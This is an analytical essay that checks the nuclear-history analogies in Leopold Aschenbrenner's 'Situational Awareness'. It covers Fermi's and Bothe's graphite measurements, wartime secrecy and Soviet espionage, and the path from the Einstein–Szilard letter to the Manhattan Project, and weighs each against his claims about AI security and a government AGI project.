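# Nuclear history in Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

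## What the essay argues and how it uses the history of the bomb

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is a 165-page series of essays on where artificial intelligence is heading and what the United States should do about it. Aschenbrenner predicts AI systems that can do the work of human experts by about 2027, far more capable ones soon afterwards, and a US government project to build them. He uses the history of the atomic bomb throughout, sometimes as illustration and sometimes as evidence.

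Aschenbrenner graduated from Columbia University at nineteen, top of his class, according to a course page from Aalborg University. He later worked at OpenAI on a team that looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. By his account, reported in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, and the company treated this as a leak. He published the series on 4 June 2024 and launched an investment fund alongside it, which later managed more than $1.5 billion. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, a direct reply to Aschenbrenner, counts such financial incentives among the reasons to read such claims closely. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that the essay circulated widely in technology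 and government. Ivanka Trump also recommended it publicly.

### The chain of argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work of human experts. Aschenbrenner considers AI research the most important part of that work. He estimates when AGI will arrive by extending trends. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown roughly threefold a year, and the efficiency of the methods has improved at a similar rate. Models have also gained from what he calls "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can use tools. Together these gains took OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2, in 2019) to that of a smart high-schooler (GPT-4, in 2023), and he thinks it "strikingly plausible" that a second jump of that size will reach AGI by 2027.

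Kannegieter doubted the date, arguing that scale alone would not fix the models' failures of reasoning. The examples, such as GPT-4's poor multi-digit arithmetic, date from mid-2024, and later models have overcome these failures. About sixteen months after the essay's publication, *Retrospective Book Review*, by the writer of the newsletter AGI Friday, found that none of the forecasts based on trendlines looked particularly wrong so far.

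The next step is the intelligence explosion, a rapid climb from AGI to superintelligence (AI much more capable than the best humans) once AI systems do AI research themselves. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that the computers of 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, and that these could make a decade of progress in methods in a year. Such a process can sustain itself if each tenfold gain makes further progress less than ten times harder. He roughly estimates that this condition holds, because methods improved about a hundredfold in four years while the research staff at a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold. He grants that automated researchers would still have to share a limited supply of computers for their experiments, and calls this probably the most important bottleneck, but he doesn't think it would prevent a tenfold speed-up.

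In *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how decisive a technological lead can be in war. A US-led coalition that was 20 to 30 years ahead lost 292 dead, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. China could compete by building power plants and computing centres faster than the United States and by stealing from American laboratories. It could take model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model) and algorithmic secrets (unpublished methods that make training more effective). A narrow lead would leave no time to make the systems safe.

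*IV. The Project* is named after the AGI effort that Aschenbrenner expects the US government to lead by 2027 or 2028. He calls his main claim there descriptive, meaning that this will happen whether or not anybody likes it. But the chapter also argues at length for The Project and concludes that it is the only sane option. Evidence that governments tend to take over decisive military technologies would support his forecast, but it would not show that they handle them well. He admits that he isn't confident a government project would be competent.

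Aschenbrenner supports his forecast with the example of Covid as well as the bomb. In late February 2020 almost nobody around him took the epidemic seriously, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He uses Boeing as a model of how private firms and the military might work together. The company built bombers with the armed forces, then used what it had learned to build the 707 airliner.

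### The physics and the dates

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium atom, the nucleus can split into two lighter ones, a process called fission. This releases a great deal of energy and, on average, two or three new neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. If each fission causes exactly one more, the reaction runs steadily, as in a reactor. If each causes two, the number of fissions doubles with every generation, and after eighty generations about 10²⁴ nuclei have split, roughly as many as there are in half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, those eighty generations take about a millionth of a second.

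Natural uranium does not readily sustain a chain reaction. More than 99 percent of it is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. The rare form, uranium-235, splits easily, and slow neutrons split it far more effectively than fast ones. A reactor that runs on natural uranium therefore needs a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. Bomb programmes use such reactors to turn some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, a bomb material. The bomb works with fast neutrons, so it needs no moderator.

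The main dates are these:

- December 1938: Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann find evidence of fission in Berlin. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explain it.
- August 1939: Albert Einstein signs a letter to President Roosevelt, which the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard helped to write, about the possibility of a bomb. War begins in Europe a month later.
- September 1942: General Leslie Groves takes charge of the Manhattan Project, the US-led programme to build the bomb.
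- December 1942: Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago starts the first reactor, with graphite as its moderator.
- 1943: The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, opens under J. Robert Oppenheimer.
- July 1945: The first test succeeds in the New Mexico desert.
- August 1945: The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

### Where the bomb appears in the essay

The references run from the introduction to the last chapter:

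- The introduction compares people in AI with Szilard, Oppenheimer and Edward Teller, the physicist who championed the hydrogen bomb.
- Chapter II opens with the step from the atomic to the hydrogen bomb, as a parallel for the step from AGI to superintelligence. It closes with the physicists who thought a chain reaction too far-fetched to act on.
- *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, on the industrial build-up, begins with Niels Bohr's remark that the bomb had required turning the whole country into a factory. Aschenbrenner then compares AI investment with Manhattan Project spending, and computing centres abroad with nuclear weapons built and stored abroad.
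- *IIIb. Lock Down the Labs* tells of Szilard's campaign for secrecy and Fermi's unpublished graphite measurement.
- Chapter IIId invokes the nonproliferation regime, the treaties, inspections and incentives that limit the spread of nuclear weapons.
- Chapter IV covers the slow official response to Einstein's letter and the wartime Quebec Agreement between Britain and the United States. It carries a photograph of Oppenheimer with Groves.
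- Chapter V starts with James Chadwick, the British physicist who discovered the neutron.

The chapter on controlling superintelligence is an exception, at least in its choice of opening. *IIIc. Superalignment* begins with Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice".

Aschenbrenner's main historical source is Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), a long narrative history. The opening quotation of the security chapter comes from it, as do the page references for Szilard's campaign and the graphite story. Aschenbrenner draws on the book to argue for tighter security at AI laboratories. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who found the book "as great as people say", had drawn a different lesson from it a year earlier. In *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023), he thought that Bohr had been right to press for openness between countries, and that secrecy about the general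 science had not prevented an arms race.

Aschenbrenner uses these episodes in three ways. First, he predicts that the government will ignore AI and then mobilize, just as it ignored Szilard and then mobilized. Second, he draws advice from them. For example, he tells laboratories to guard their methods because secrecy once hindered Germany, and he tells Washington to offer other countries a nuclear-style bargain. A reader can test both uses by checking the history and asking whether AI resembles it in the respects that matter. Third, he casts a few hundred AI insiders as the successors of the atomic physicists, which is harder to check because it concerns the people.

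### The insiders as physicists

Aschenbrenner opens by claiming that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understand what is coming. He says that others once called them crazy, but that they foresaw the advances of recent years by trusting the trendlines. He writes that it "remains to be seen" whether they are right about the next few years. They may prove "an odd footnote in history", or they may be remembered "like Szilard and Oppenheimer and Teller".

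Those three make a strange set of models, because they were all important but acted too differently to show anyone how to behave. Szilard spent years urging governments to build the bomb and then, in July 1945, petitioned the president not to use it on Japan without first giving a warning and a chance to surrender. Oppenheimer led the laboratory that built it and later opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Teller campaigned for that programme, and his testimony in 1954 helped end Oppenheimer's career as a government adviser.

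The closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, is darker. Its epigraph is Chadwick's recollection of realizing in the spring of 1941 that a nuclear bomb was "not only possible — it was inevitable". He had nobody to talk to and began taking sleeping pills, which he said 28 years later he had taken every night since. Aschenbrenner expresses a similar unease, writing that the burdens of history are heavy and that he "would not choose this". He grew up imagining that capable people would take charge in a crisis, but now believes that no such team is coming. He thinks the fate of the world rests for a few years on his readers, their friends and their friends' friends, whom he calls "great and honorable people" but "just people".

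Chadwick lost sleep because he expected that the ideas "could not be peculiar to us" for long, and that everybody would soon have them and some country would act. Barak, drawing on Rhodes, makes the same observation that once the news of fission was out, scientists in Germany, France, Russia, Japan, Britain and the United States each saw that a bomb might be possible. Chadwick's fear is a good reason to expect a race, but it gives little support to the idea that a few hundred people in one city control the outcome.

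One reader, replying to Aschenbrenner on a discussion forum, argued that a story in which the world sleeps while a few enlightened people see the truth has the shape of a conspiracy theory. The Manhattan Project, a real secret undertaking, gives that story credibility it hasn't earned, in the critic's view. The Manhattan Project was an organized effort to build one weapon, whereas thousands of people around the world work on AI, in universities and companies, for both commercial and scientific reasons. The critic thought it was worse that the story lets people dismiss anyone who disagrees as asleep, without answering their arguments. The critic did not accuse Aschenbrenner of bad faith.

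Part of this criticism is mistaken. Aschenbrenner mostly likens the AI of 2024 to the physics of 1939 and 1940, before the Manhattan Project, when fission research was also scattered over many universities and several countries. He also engages with opposing arguments. The chapter on the intelligence explosion sets out five possible bottlenecks and gives a friend's counterargument at some length. The "odd footnote" line is a real concession, and he repeats it at the end when he says that he has almost certainly got important parts of the story wrong.

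But this concession is only about whether the insiders are right. It doesn't soften Aschenbrenner's description of outsiders, who in the introduction lack "the faintest glimmer" of what is about to hit them, and whose pundits suffer from "willful blindness". The critic has a point here, and Aschenbrenner's own history strengthens it. By his telling, the people who played down the bomb in 1939 included Fermi and Bohr, who knew as much about nuclear physics as anyone alive, so the disagreement was among insiders. A sceptic about AI might be a bystander who hasn't been paying attention, or might be in Bohr's position, and being in the minority, as Szilard was, doesn't help anyone tell which.

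The physicists had more measurements to guide them than AI researchers do. By early 1939 experiments at Columbia University indicated that each fission released about two neutrons, and physicists could estimate with pen and paper how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. Barak, discussing the nuclear analogy in general, thinks AI has nothing comparable. In his view, researchers can forecast near-term scores on particular tests fairly well, but not what those scores will mean for the world. Aschenbrenner's trendlines are forecasts of the first kind and have held up well so far, but his claims about armies and governments are forecasts of the second kind.

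## Szilard, Fermi and the secret graphite measurement

The security chapter of Situational Awareness opens with an evening meeting in 1939 in the office of the physicist Eugene Wigner. Szilard presented the Columbia measurements of neutrons from fission. He and his friends then tried to persuade Bohr that physicists should continue the research but stop publishing it, for fear that the Nazis would build a bomb first. Bohr replied that nobody would ever get energy out of the nucleus, and that "secrecy must never be introduced into physics".

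Near the end of the chapter, Aschenbrenner recounts how Fermi finished measurements in the autumn of 1940 suggesting that graphite would work as a moderator. When Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, Fermi "really lost his temper", and he reluctantly agreed only after more appeals. Early in 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, made a faulty measurement and concluded that graphite absorbs too many neutrons. The Germans had no American figure to check this against, so they turned to heavy water (water made with a heavy form of hydrogen). Aschenbrenner calls this a decisive wrong path that "ultimately doomed the German nuclear weapons effort".

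He draws the lesson that AI laboratories must protect their algorithmic secrets now and their model weights soon. He estimates that stolen methods could be worth ten to a hundred times more computing power to China, and so matter more than American export controls on chips. Weights will matter most once the models are very powerful, but securing them takes years of preparation. Aschenbrenner wants computing centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, researchers working in sealed rooms, strict vetting and constant monitoring of staff, and regular test attacks by the National Security Agency. He reports one security expert's estimate that even after a crash security effort by private companies, China could probably still steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority. Only something like a government project would bring the chance of theft below ten percent.

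The graphite story supports all this only if Fermi had a favourable result to hide, publishing it would have corrected Bothe's mistake, Germany could have made pure enough graphite, and a graphite reactor would have led to a bomb before the war ended.

### The campaign of 1939 and 1940

Aschenbrenner writes that most physicists rebuffed Szilard. The historian Weart describes more support for him in *Scientists with a secret*. Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!" But in March 1939, after a long argument with Szilard and Teller, he agreed to go along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers. Two leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised their support. Even Bohr, who doubted that the plan could work, drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to hold back its results.

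The plan failed in Paris. Frédéric Joliot's team had heard about it only from Szilard and another refugee, Victor Weisskopf, and could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to it. They feared losing priority, and with it the money for their work on nuclear power. Fermi had written to Joliot two days after Szilard's first letter without mentioning secrecy, which probably weakened Szilard's case. The French published, and it took more than a year for self-censorship to become fairly complete. By then scientists had more to hide. Weart lists three unpublished discoveries from the spring of 1940: that carbon is a suitable moderator, that reactors can make plutonium, and that enough uranium-235 can be separated for a bomb.

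### What Fermi and Bothe measured

Physicists express how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons as a target area, called its absorption cross-section, in barns (10⁻²⁴ square centimetres) or millibarns. In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson, using about four tons of commercial graphite, measured carbon's cross-section as 3.0 millibarns. That was low enough to be encouraging, so Fermi did have a result worth keeping secret. Their report is dated September, which may be why Aschenbrenner puts the result in the autumn.

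Park, Herzele and Koeth (2025), in *Myths of nuclear graphite in World War II, with original translations*, reviewed the wartime reports from both sides, translated the German ones and reanalyzed the measurements with modern data. They think Fermi got such a good number largely by mistake. He used cadmium to screen out slow neutrons and assumed that it stops only the slowest. It also stops somewhat faster ones, so his method understated absorption. A repeat of the measurement in 1942 gave 4.9 millibarns.

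Fermi's side had also become less confident in graphite by the time Bothe did his experiment. In early January 1941 Fermi burned a sample of graphite to test the ash for boron, an element that absorbs neutrons very strongly. The ash absorbed less than half as many neutrons as an earlier analysis by Herbert MacPherson, a physicist at the graphite maker National Carbon, had implied. Szilard suspected that boron had escaped in the fire, but MacPherson doubted it. In February Szilard wrote in a funding request that work on other moderators, including heavy water, seemed more promising. EPJ H's own summary, *Revisiting the failure of Germany’s wartime nuclear program* (2025), says the same pessimistic tests dissuaded both Fermi and Bothe. That slightly overstates the effect on Fermi, who kept building experimental graphite piles.

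Bothe and his colleague Peter Jensen had meanwhile built a sphere 110 centimetres across from Siemens electrographite, probably the purest carbon made in quantity in Germany. They put a neutron source at the centre, lowered the sphere into water and counted neutrons at two distances from the centre, with and without a cadmium skin to block slow neutrons coming back from the water. The difference gave the diffusion length, a measure of how far slow neutrons spread through the graphite before nuclei absorb them. Bothe and Jensen measured 36 centimetres, compared with the 61 implied by the values that Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, had assumed.

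The diffusion length ℓ depends on two properties of carbon at once:

ℓ² = 1 / (3N²σₛσₐ)

Here N is the number of atoms per cubic centimetre, and σₛ and σₐ are the cross-sections for scattering and absorbing a neutron. Measuring ℓ fixes only the product of the two cross-sections, so too low a value for scattering gives too high a value for absorption. This was part of what went wrong in Heidelberg. According to Park and colleagues, both the Germans and the Americans relied on an inaccurate scattering figure that went back to an openly published 1935 measurement at Columbia.

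Boron caused the rest of the error. Bothe and Jensen checked for impurities by burning 3.6 kilograms of their graphite and testing the 3.3 grams of ash. The ash absorbed about 7 percent of the neutrons, but impurities would have had to absorb about 25 percent to explain the short diffusion length. They therefore attributed the short diffusion length to the carbon itself and gave its cross-section as 7.5 millibarns, plus or minus 1. Karl-Heinz Höcker in Berlin had calculated that a graphite reactor would stop multiplying neutrons at 7.8 millibarns. Fermi and Bothe had done the same ash test within two weeks of each other and run into the same puzzle.

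### Would publication have corrected Bothe?

Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, corrected Bothe within three months. In April 1941 Hanle analyzed the Siemens graphite spectroscopically, without burning it, and found between two and ten boron atoms per million carbon atoms. Nine would have accounted for all of Bothe's excess. Hanle also suggested that some boron had boiled off when the graphite was burned, much as Szilard had suggested in New York. By March 1942 Hanle had narrowed the range to between six and eight. With the modern values that Park and colleagues use, seven boron atoms per million add about 4.3 millibarns to carbon's own 3.15. Bothe's figure of 7.5 was therefore about right for the impure graphite he measured, but too high for pure carbon.

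The German Army's review of the project in February 1942 took the boron into account and concluded that the true figure for carbon was probably lower than Bothe's. The Germans had therefore found the correction without Fermi's help, but the review still rejected graphite on the grounds that anything purer was practically impossible to produce.

Publication in 1940 might have mattered more, because the Germans would have learned from Fermi's figure that graphite from an American supplier was apparently good enough. They might then have looked harder for a clean source before Bothe's result discouraged them. This is the best case for Aschenbrenner's version, but it depends on whether they could have found any clean graphite.

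### Could Germany have made clean graphite?

American manufacturers made graphite from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining. The Germans made theirs from coal, which leaves more boron in the graphite. One American sample from December 1940 had roughly an eighth as much boron as Bothe's, but even that left the Columbia physicists unsure. The breakthrough came in the winter of 1941–42, when two physicists visiting the Speer company in Pennsylvania learned of an exceptionally pure coke from a nearby refinery. In May 1942 Fermi's team tested graphite made from it and reached a multiplication factor of 0.995, meaning each generation of neutrons was 99.5 percent as large as the one before.

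The remaining work was industrial. The government commandeered the capacity of National Carbon, the largest manufacturer. The company raised its furnaces from 2,400 to about 3,000 degrees, ran them for twice as long, and washed its workers' clothes in boron-free soap. Fermi's first working reactor contained about 350 tonnes of graphite.

Germany was short of all kinds of coke. By 1941 it was making only about half the steel its armed forces wanted, and steelmaking had priority for the coke available. Park and colleagues conclude that giving up graphite was a rational response to these shortages and to wartime priorities.

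However, some evidence suggests that Germany could have obtained purer carbon. After the war, a former director of the Siemens graphite works told Heisenberg that the firm could have delivered purer material for scientific purposes at any time, but nobody had asked. Heisenberg agreed that this was probably true and blamed the authorities' lack of interest. Georg Joos had also shown in March 1940 that carbon made from sugar contained almost no boron, and he proposed ordering a few kilograms. Either source might have given Bothe a sample pure enough for a correct measurement. But a reactor would have needed hundreds of tonnes, and the chlorine treatment that could strip boron from ordinary graphite came only in 1947.

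Historians have been moving away from Aschenbrenner's story. Reed (2020), in *Walther Bothe's Graphite*, still called the measurement crucial and thought it had set the German programme back irreparably. Six years later, he and two co-authors accepted the new findings in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026). They even call Bothe's measurement "absolutely correct", which is too kind, since he drew the wrong conclusion about carbon. They also date the German choice of heavy water to May 1940 but explain it by an experiment of January 1941. Walker, in *Nazis and the Bomb*, had already called the Bothe story a myth, for a different reason. In his view, the Germans chose heavy water because a plant in occupied Norway seemed able to meet their initial needs cheaply.

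### From a reactor to a bomb

Even if Germany had got its graphite, a bomb programme would have needed reactors much larger than the American pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, plus a chemical plant to extract plutonium from intensely radioactive fuel, probably underground because of the bombing. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power, and the Nagasaki bomb needed about six kilograms. The Oak Ridge reactor, which ran at up to four megawatts, would have taken more than five years to make that much. It held 100 tonnes of uranium metal, while Germany produced less than 14 tonnes in the whole war.

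Popp and colleagues think Germany might just have been able to build a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had started a coordinated programme by mid-1940, but it never started one. They stress that no German physicist worked out how a bomb would function, as Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls did in Birmingham in a few days in 1940. Without a paper like theirs, German officials had no basis for deciding to spend billions.

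Walker puts more weight on the course of the war. While Germany was winning quickly, nobody needed a wonder weapon. In the winter of 1941–42, with the army stopped in Russia and the United States in the war, Army Ordnance first asked its scientists when they could deliver one. They answered that a bomb was possible in principle but would take enormous resources and not come soon. The Army kept the work at laboratory scale. Walker gives the same reason in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), that a German bomb could not have come in time to affect the outcome.

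Popp and colleagues dispute Walker's view that the scientists did as much as they could with what they had. The disagreement is old, and Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) describes how both sides have found support in the same secret recordings of captured German physicists. Who is right hardly matters to the graphite story, because in both accounts Germany declined to build a bomb industry, and a more accurate measurement of carbon would not have created one.

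### What secrecy achieved

Physicists did publish one important secret, which provides a rough test of how much publication helped Germany. In June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium bombarded with neutrons turns into element 93, which decays into element 94 (plutonium). Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a colleague of Heisenberg's, drew on work of this kind to conclude that a reactor could produce a bomb explosive, and in 1941 he applied for a patent. The paper was a bigger hint than anything in Fermi's graphite data, but according to Popp and colleagues, the German project did no practical work on the idea in the following year and a half.

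Secrecy was more useful against opponents who were ready to act, but they could also learn from the silence itself. Herbert York, in a passage quoted by JF Ptak Science Books, reports a Soviet physicist's recollection that American silence about a Soviet fission discovery helped convince Moscow that the Americans were building a bomb. Peierls, by contrast, concluded that Germany had no crash programme because he saw prominent physicists publishing as usual in its physics journals.

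Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data*, the main history of American nuclear secrecy, starts with the physicists' voluntary restraint and then covers how the government took control. A 2021 review in Inference gives the example of Glenn Seaborg's group in California, which submitted letters on the discovery of plutonium, but the public saw the details only after the war. By then the bombing of Hiroshima had revealed the most valuable fact, that a bomb could be built. Wellerstein's Physics Today article *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes how nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out in the autumn of 1945 to learn how the bomb worked and published what they found.

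Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American at the laboratory, also passed on information. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. By common estimates, espionage saved the Soviet project a year or two, although the Soviets still had to find the uranium and build the reactors.

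Soviet espionage is a much better precedent for Aschenbrenner than graphite. He thinks that a lead of one or two years, rather than one or two months, could decide whether there is time to make superintelligence safe, and the spies saved the Soviet Union about a year or two. Fuchs also handed over a finished design, which is closer to stolen model weights than to a withheld measurement. The comparison may understate the danger, because a thief with the weights needs only computers to run them.

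The same history gives less reason to trust vetting. In August 1940 US military intelligence advised against employing Fermi or Szilard on secret work, calling Fermi "undoubtedly a Fascist" and Szilard "very pro-German", as The New York Review of Books recounts. Both judgements were wrong, and Fuchs, a communist, was cleared. Aschenbrenner wants to restrict the most important methods to the few dozen people at each laboratory who need them, and to vet and monitor those people intensively. These measures would have made Fuchs's spying harder, but the restriction would not have excluded him, because he needed the information for his job.

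### Secrets in AI and the leak forecast

Fermi measured a constant of nature, so any competent group with enough graphite could repeat his work. Some AI methods may also be found by more than one laboratory once several are working on the same problem. Weart's *Secrecy, simultaneous discovery, and the theory of nuclear reactors* describes how physicists in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, cut off from one another by wartime secrecy, independently found the same basic formula for reactors at least six times. But only two of the groups connected it to their experiments. That supports Aschenbrenner somewhat, because the secrets he fears losing include the practical details of making an idea work. He also points out that trading firms keep their advantage for years, although an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation.

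The graphite history counts most against Aschenbrenner's ranking of secrets above chips. In January 1941, the Americans and the Germans were about equally confused about carbon. The Americans got ahead because they had better coke and the factories to process it. The nearest equivalent in AI is the supply of advanced chips, which export controls are meant to restrict.

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. His main example of theft was a Google engineer who copied confidential AI files in 2022 and 2023 by pasting them into a notes program and saving them as PDFs. The case shows how weak security was even at the company he thought had the best security of any AI laboratory, but it can't count towards the forecast because it happened before he made it.

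The best-known Chinese advance of the period came from DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou. Aschenbrenner had named reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, among the likely sources of the next breakthrough, and he thought China would be stuck without such American secrets. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained this way to reason at length before answering, but kept the training method secret. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, with its weights and a paper explaining how to train it. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Even if that is true, it is different from stealing a secret method, because anyone with an account can collect outputs.

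R1 is therefore poor evidence of a leak. OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, much as Hiroshima had shown that a bomb was possible, and a capable group then worked out how to do it independently and published its method. The sealed rooms Aschenbrenner proposed would not have prevented that. He may still be right that spies took other things, because a successful theft can stay hidden for years, as Fuchs's did until 1950. But he also wrote that a failure to protect algorithmic secrets was probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive. R1 counts against that, because DeepSeek caught up within months on the kind of method he had in mind, and theft isn't needed to explain how.

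## From the Einstein–Szilard letter to a government AGI project

Aschenbrenner thinks that only a government could protect AI laboratories from determined spies, and he expects the American government to step in. In the chapter *The Project*, he models the path on what happened from 1939 to 1941. Szilard saw early that a bomb might be possible, but others dismissed the idea and officials dawdled. Experimental results accumulated until most scientists agreed that a bomb was close, and the government decided it couldn't stay out. Aschenbrenner expects a similar consensus to form about AGI. He thinks it would be helped along by frightening demonstrations, such as a model that teaches novices to make biological weapons, and by the discovery of Chinese spies in American laboratories. He expects officials to begin asking around 2026 or 2027 whether the country needs an AGI Manhattan Project.

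In Aschenbrenner's account, Einstein's letter led to an Advisory Committee on Uranium run by incompetent officials. Fermi waited months for $6,000, about $135,000 in today's money, and Szilard thought that slow officials delayed the project by at least a year. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable. The American committee ignored the British report for months, until a full-scale effort began in December. The outline is right, but some details are wrong, and correcting them changes the explanation of why the government finally acted.

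### Two years of small sums

In March 1939, months before the letter, the head of physics at Columbia arranged for Fermi to brief the Navy, which expressed interest and did nothing, according to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945. The letter grew out of a specific worry that Germany might buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. Szilard and Wigner drove out to Long Island to ask Einstein, who knew the Belgian queen, to help them warn her government. They settled on Roosevelt only after Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, offered to deliver a letter by hand. Einstein's letter is dated 2 August, but Sachs didn't see the president until October, so officials were not to blame for the first two months of delay. The new committee met on 21 October.

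The $6,000 was Szilard's own figure. According to his account, *America 1938 through November 1940*, the physicists did not intend to ask for money at that meeting. They wanted the government's blessing so that they could raise funds privately. When the Army's representative asked how much they needed, Szilard said $2,000 for graphite, or perhaps $6,000 with the experiments that would follow. The officer then lectured them that morale, not weapons, wins wars. Wigner replied that in that case the Army could perhaps manage with a smaller budget, and the officer let them have the $2,000. A few days earlier, Szilard had also asked a private firm, the Union Carbon and Carbide Company, to lend him the graphite, but it declined to gamble with its stockholders' money.

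Aschenbrenner is right about the delays. The money came through in February 1940, and Szilard recalled that no experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium took place in America between the end of June 1939 and the following spring. Later in 1940 the chairman dissolved a technical subcommittee that included Szilard and Fermi, because he feared a congressional investigation if the government spent heavily on the advice of recent immigrants and the idea failed. Szilard said this halted the work for another six months. Together the two gaps exceed the year Szilard complained of, although Fermi was content to spend part of the first one on cosmic rays. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, while the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars.

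The officials had a scientific reason for caution. The Columbia group was working towards a reactor, which might have powered ships but would have been far too big to use as a bomb. Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, an Energy Department history.

### The British report

The calculation that changed officials' minds came from Britain, and later than Aschenbrenner says. The MAUD Committee (1941), a group of scientists advising the British government, concluded that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, that a bomber could carry the weapon, and that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943.

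The MAUD Committee's report dates from July 1941. The committee can't have finished it in March, because its damage estimate relied on a blast calculation that the Cambridge physicist G. I. Taylor sent to Chadwick on 10 May, as Brown recounts in *The blast from an Atomic Bomb*. Dating the report to March is a common mistake, which the Nuclear Museum's *The S-1 Committee* (2017) also makes. The word "inevitable" comes from Chadwick's recollection of that spring, which is the epigraph to Aschenbrenner's last chapter. Aschenbrenner probably took the word from there and attributed it to the British government. The committee called its scheme "practicable and likely to lead to decisive results in the war".

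Counting from March makes the Americans look slower than they were. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the Uranium Committee, had put the British papers in his safe, as the physicist Mark Oliphant learned when he flew in from Britain to find out why nobody had replied. But Briggs's superior Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, received a draft of the British report in July. The Energy Department's historians write in the Atomic Archive text that Bush and his colleague James Conant "immediately went to work". Bush took the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October, less than three months after the date of the final report.

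According to the Energy Department history in the Atomic Archive, "no single decision created the American atomic bomb project", so December 1941 wasn't quite the launch either. At the October meeting, Roosevelt told Bush to move quickly but not to go beyond research and development, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Reed writes that the official historians Hewlett and Anderson regard that meeting as the fundamental decision to proceed. In November, an American review confirmed the main British conclusions and estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50 million to $100 million. Bush reorganized the work in December, as the country entered the war, but Roosevelt didn't approve the production plants until June 1942.

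### How much the letter achieved

In *A bomb without Einstein?*, Wellerstein (2014) doubts that history would have gone very differently without the letter. Roosevelt had already heard about fission, and by early 1941 the committee he set up had failed to persuade the government's senior scientists that a bomb was worth trying to build. If nothing had changed, Wellerstein thinks, the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945. The Nuclear Museum calls the letter "vital" because it led to the committee and so eventually to the bomb programme. The letter did lead to the purchase of Fermi's first graphite, and the graphite work continued to the Chicago reactor and to plutonium. But the push to build a weapon came from the British estimate, which was independent of the letter.

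Aschenbrenner's account, in which most scientists are persuaded and the government follows, leaves out how few people were involved. The MAUD Committee, a trusted group, estimated the size of a bomb, its cost and a delivery date. Oliphant and others urged Bush to act on the findings, and Bush persuaded the president, who limited policy discussions to six people. They committed to the project on the basis of calculations, a year before anyone had produced a chain reaction. The committee had acknowledged that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale.

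AI is easier to demonstrate than the bomb was, because officials can watch a model at work, and this may make Aschenbrenner's forecast more plausible. But officials can't learn from a demonstration what superintelligence would cost or when it would arrive, and Vannevar Bush had estimates of both for the bomb. Bush also made his case when Britain was at war and the United States was about to enter the war. Aschenbrenner thinks the government will act even in peacetime, and the events of 1941 aren't evidence for that.

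### What The Project would look like

Aschenbrenner expects The Project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. The researchers would not have to become government employees. He thinks the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps as a joint venture between the laboratories, the cloud-computing companies and the government.

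He describes this as a departure from the nuclear precedent, in which private firms help make the components of nuclear weapons but the government never lets them possess a finished one. His plan would leave far more in private hands. But the Manhattan Project was less of a government laboratory than its reputation suggests. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, notes that the uranium and plutonium sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford took about 80 percent of the money and Los Alamos only 4 percent. Industrial contractors were essential to the project. Aschenbrenner adds that the B-29 bomber, which Boeing built for the military, cost more than the atomic bomb.

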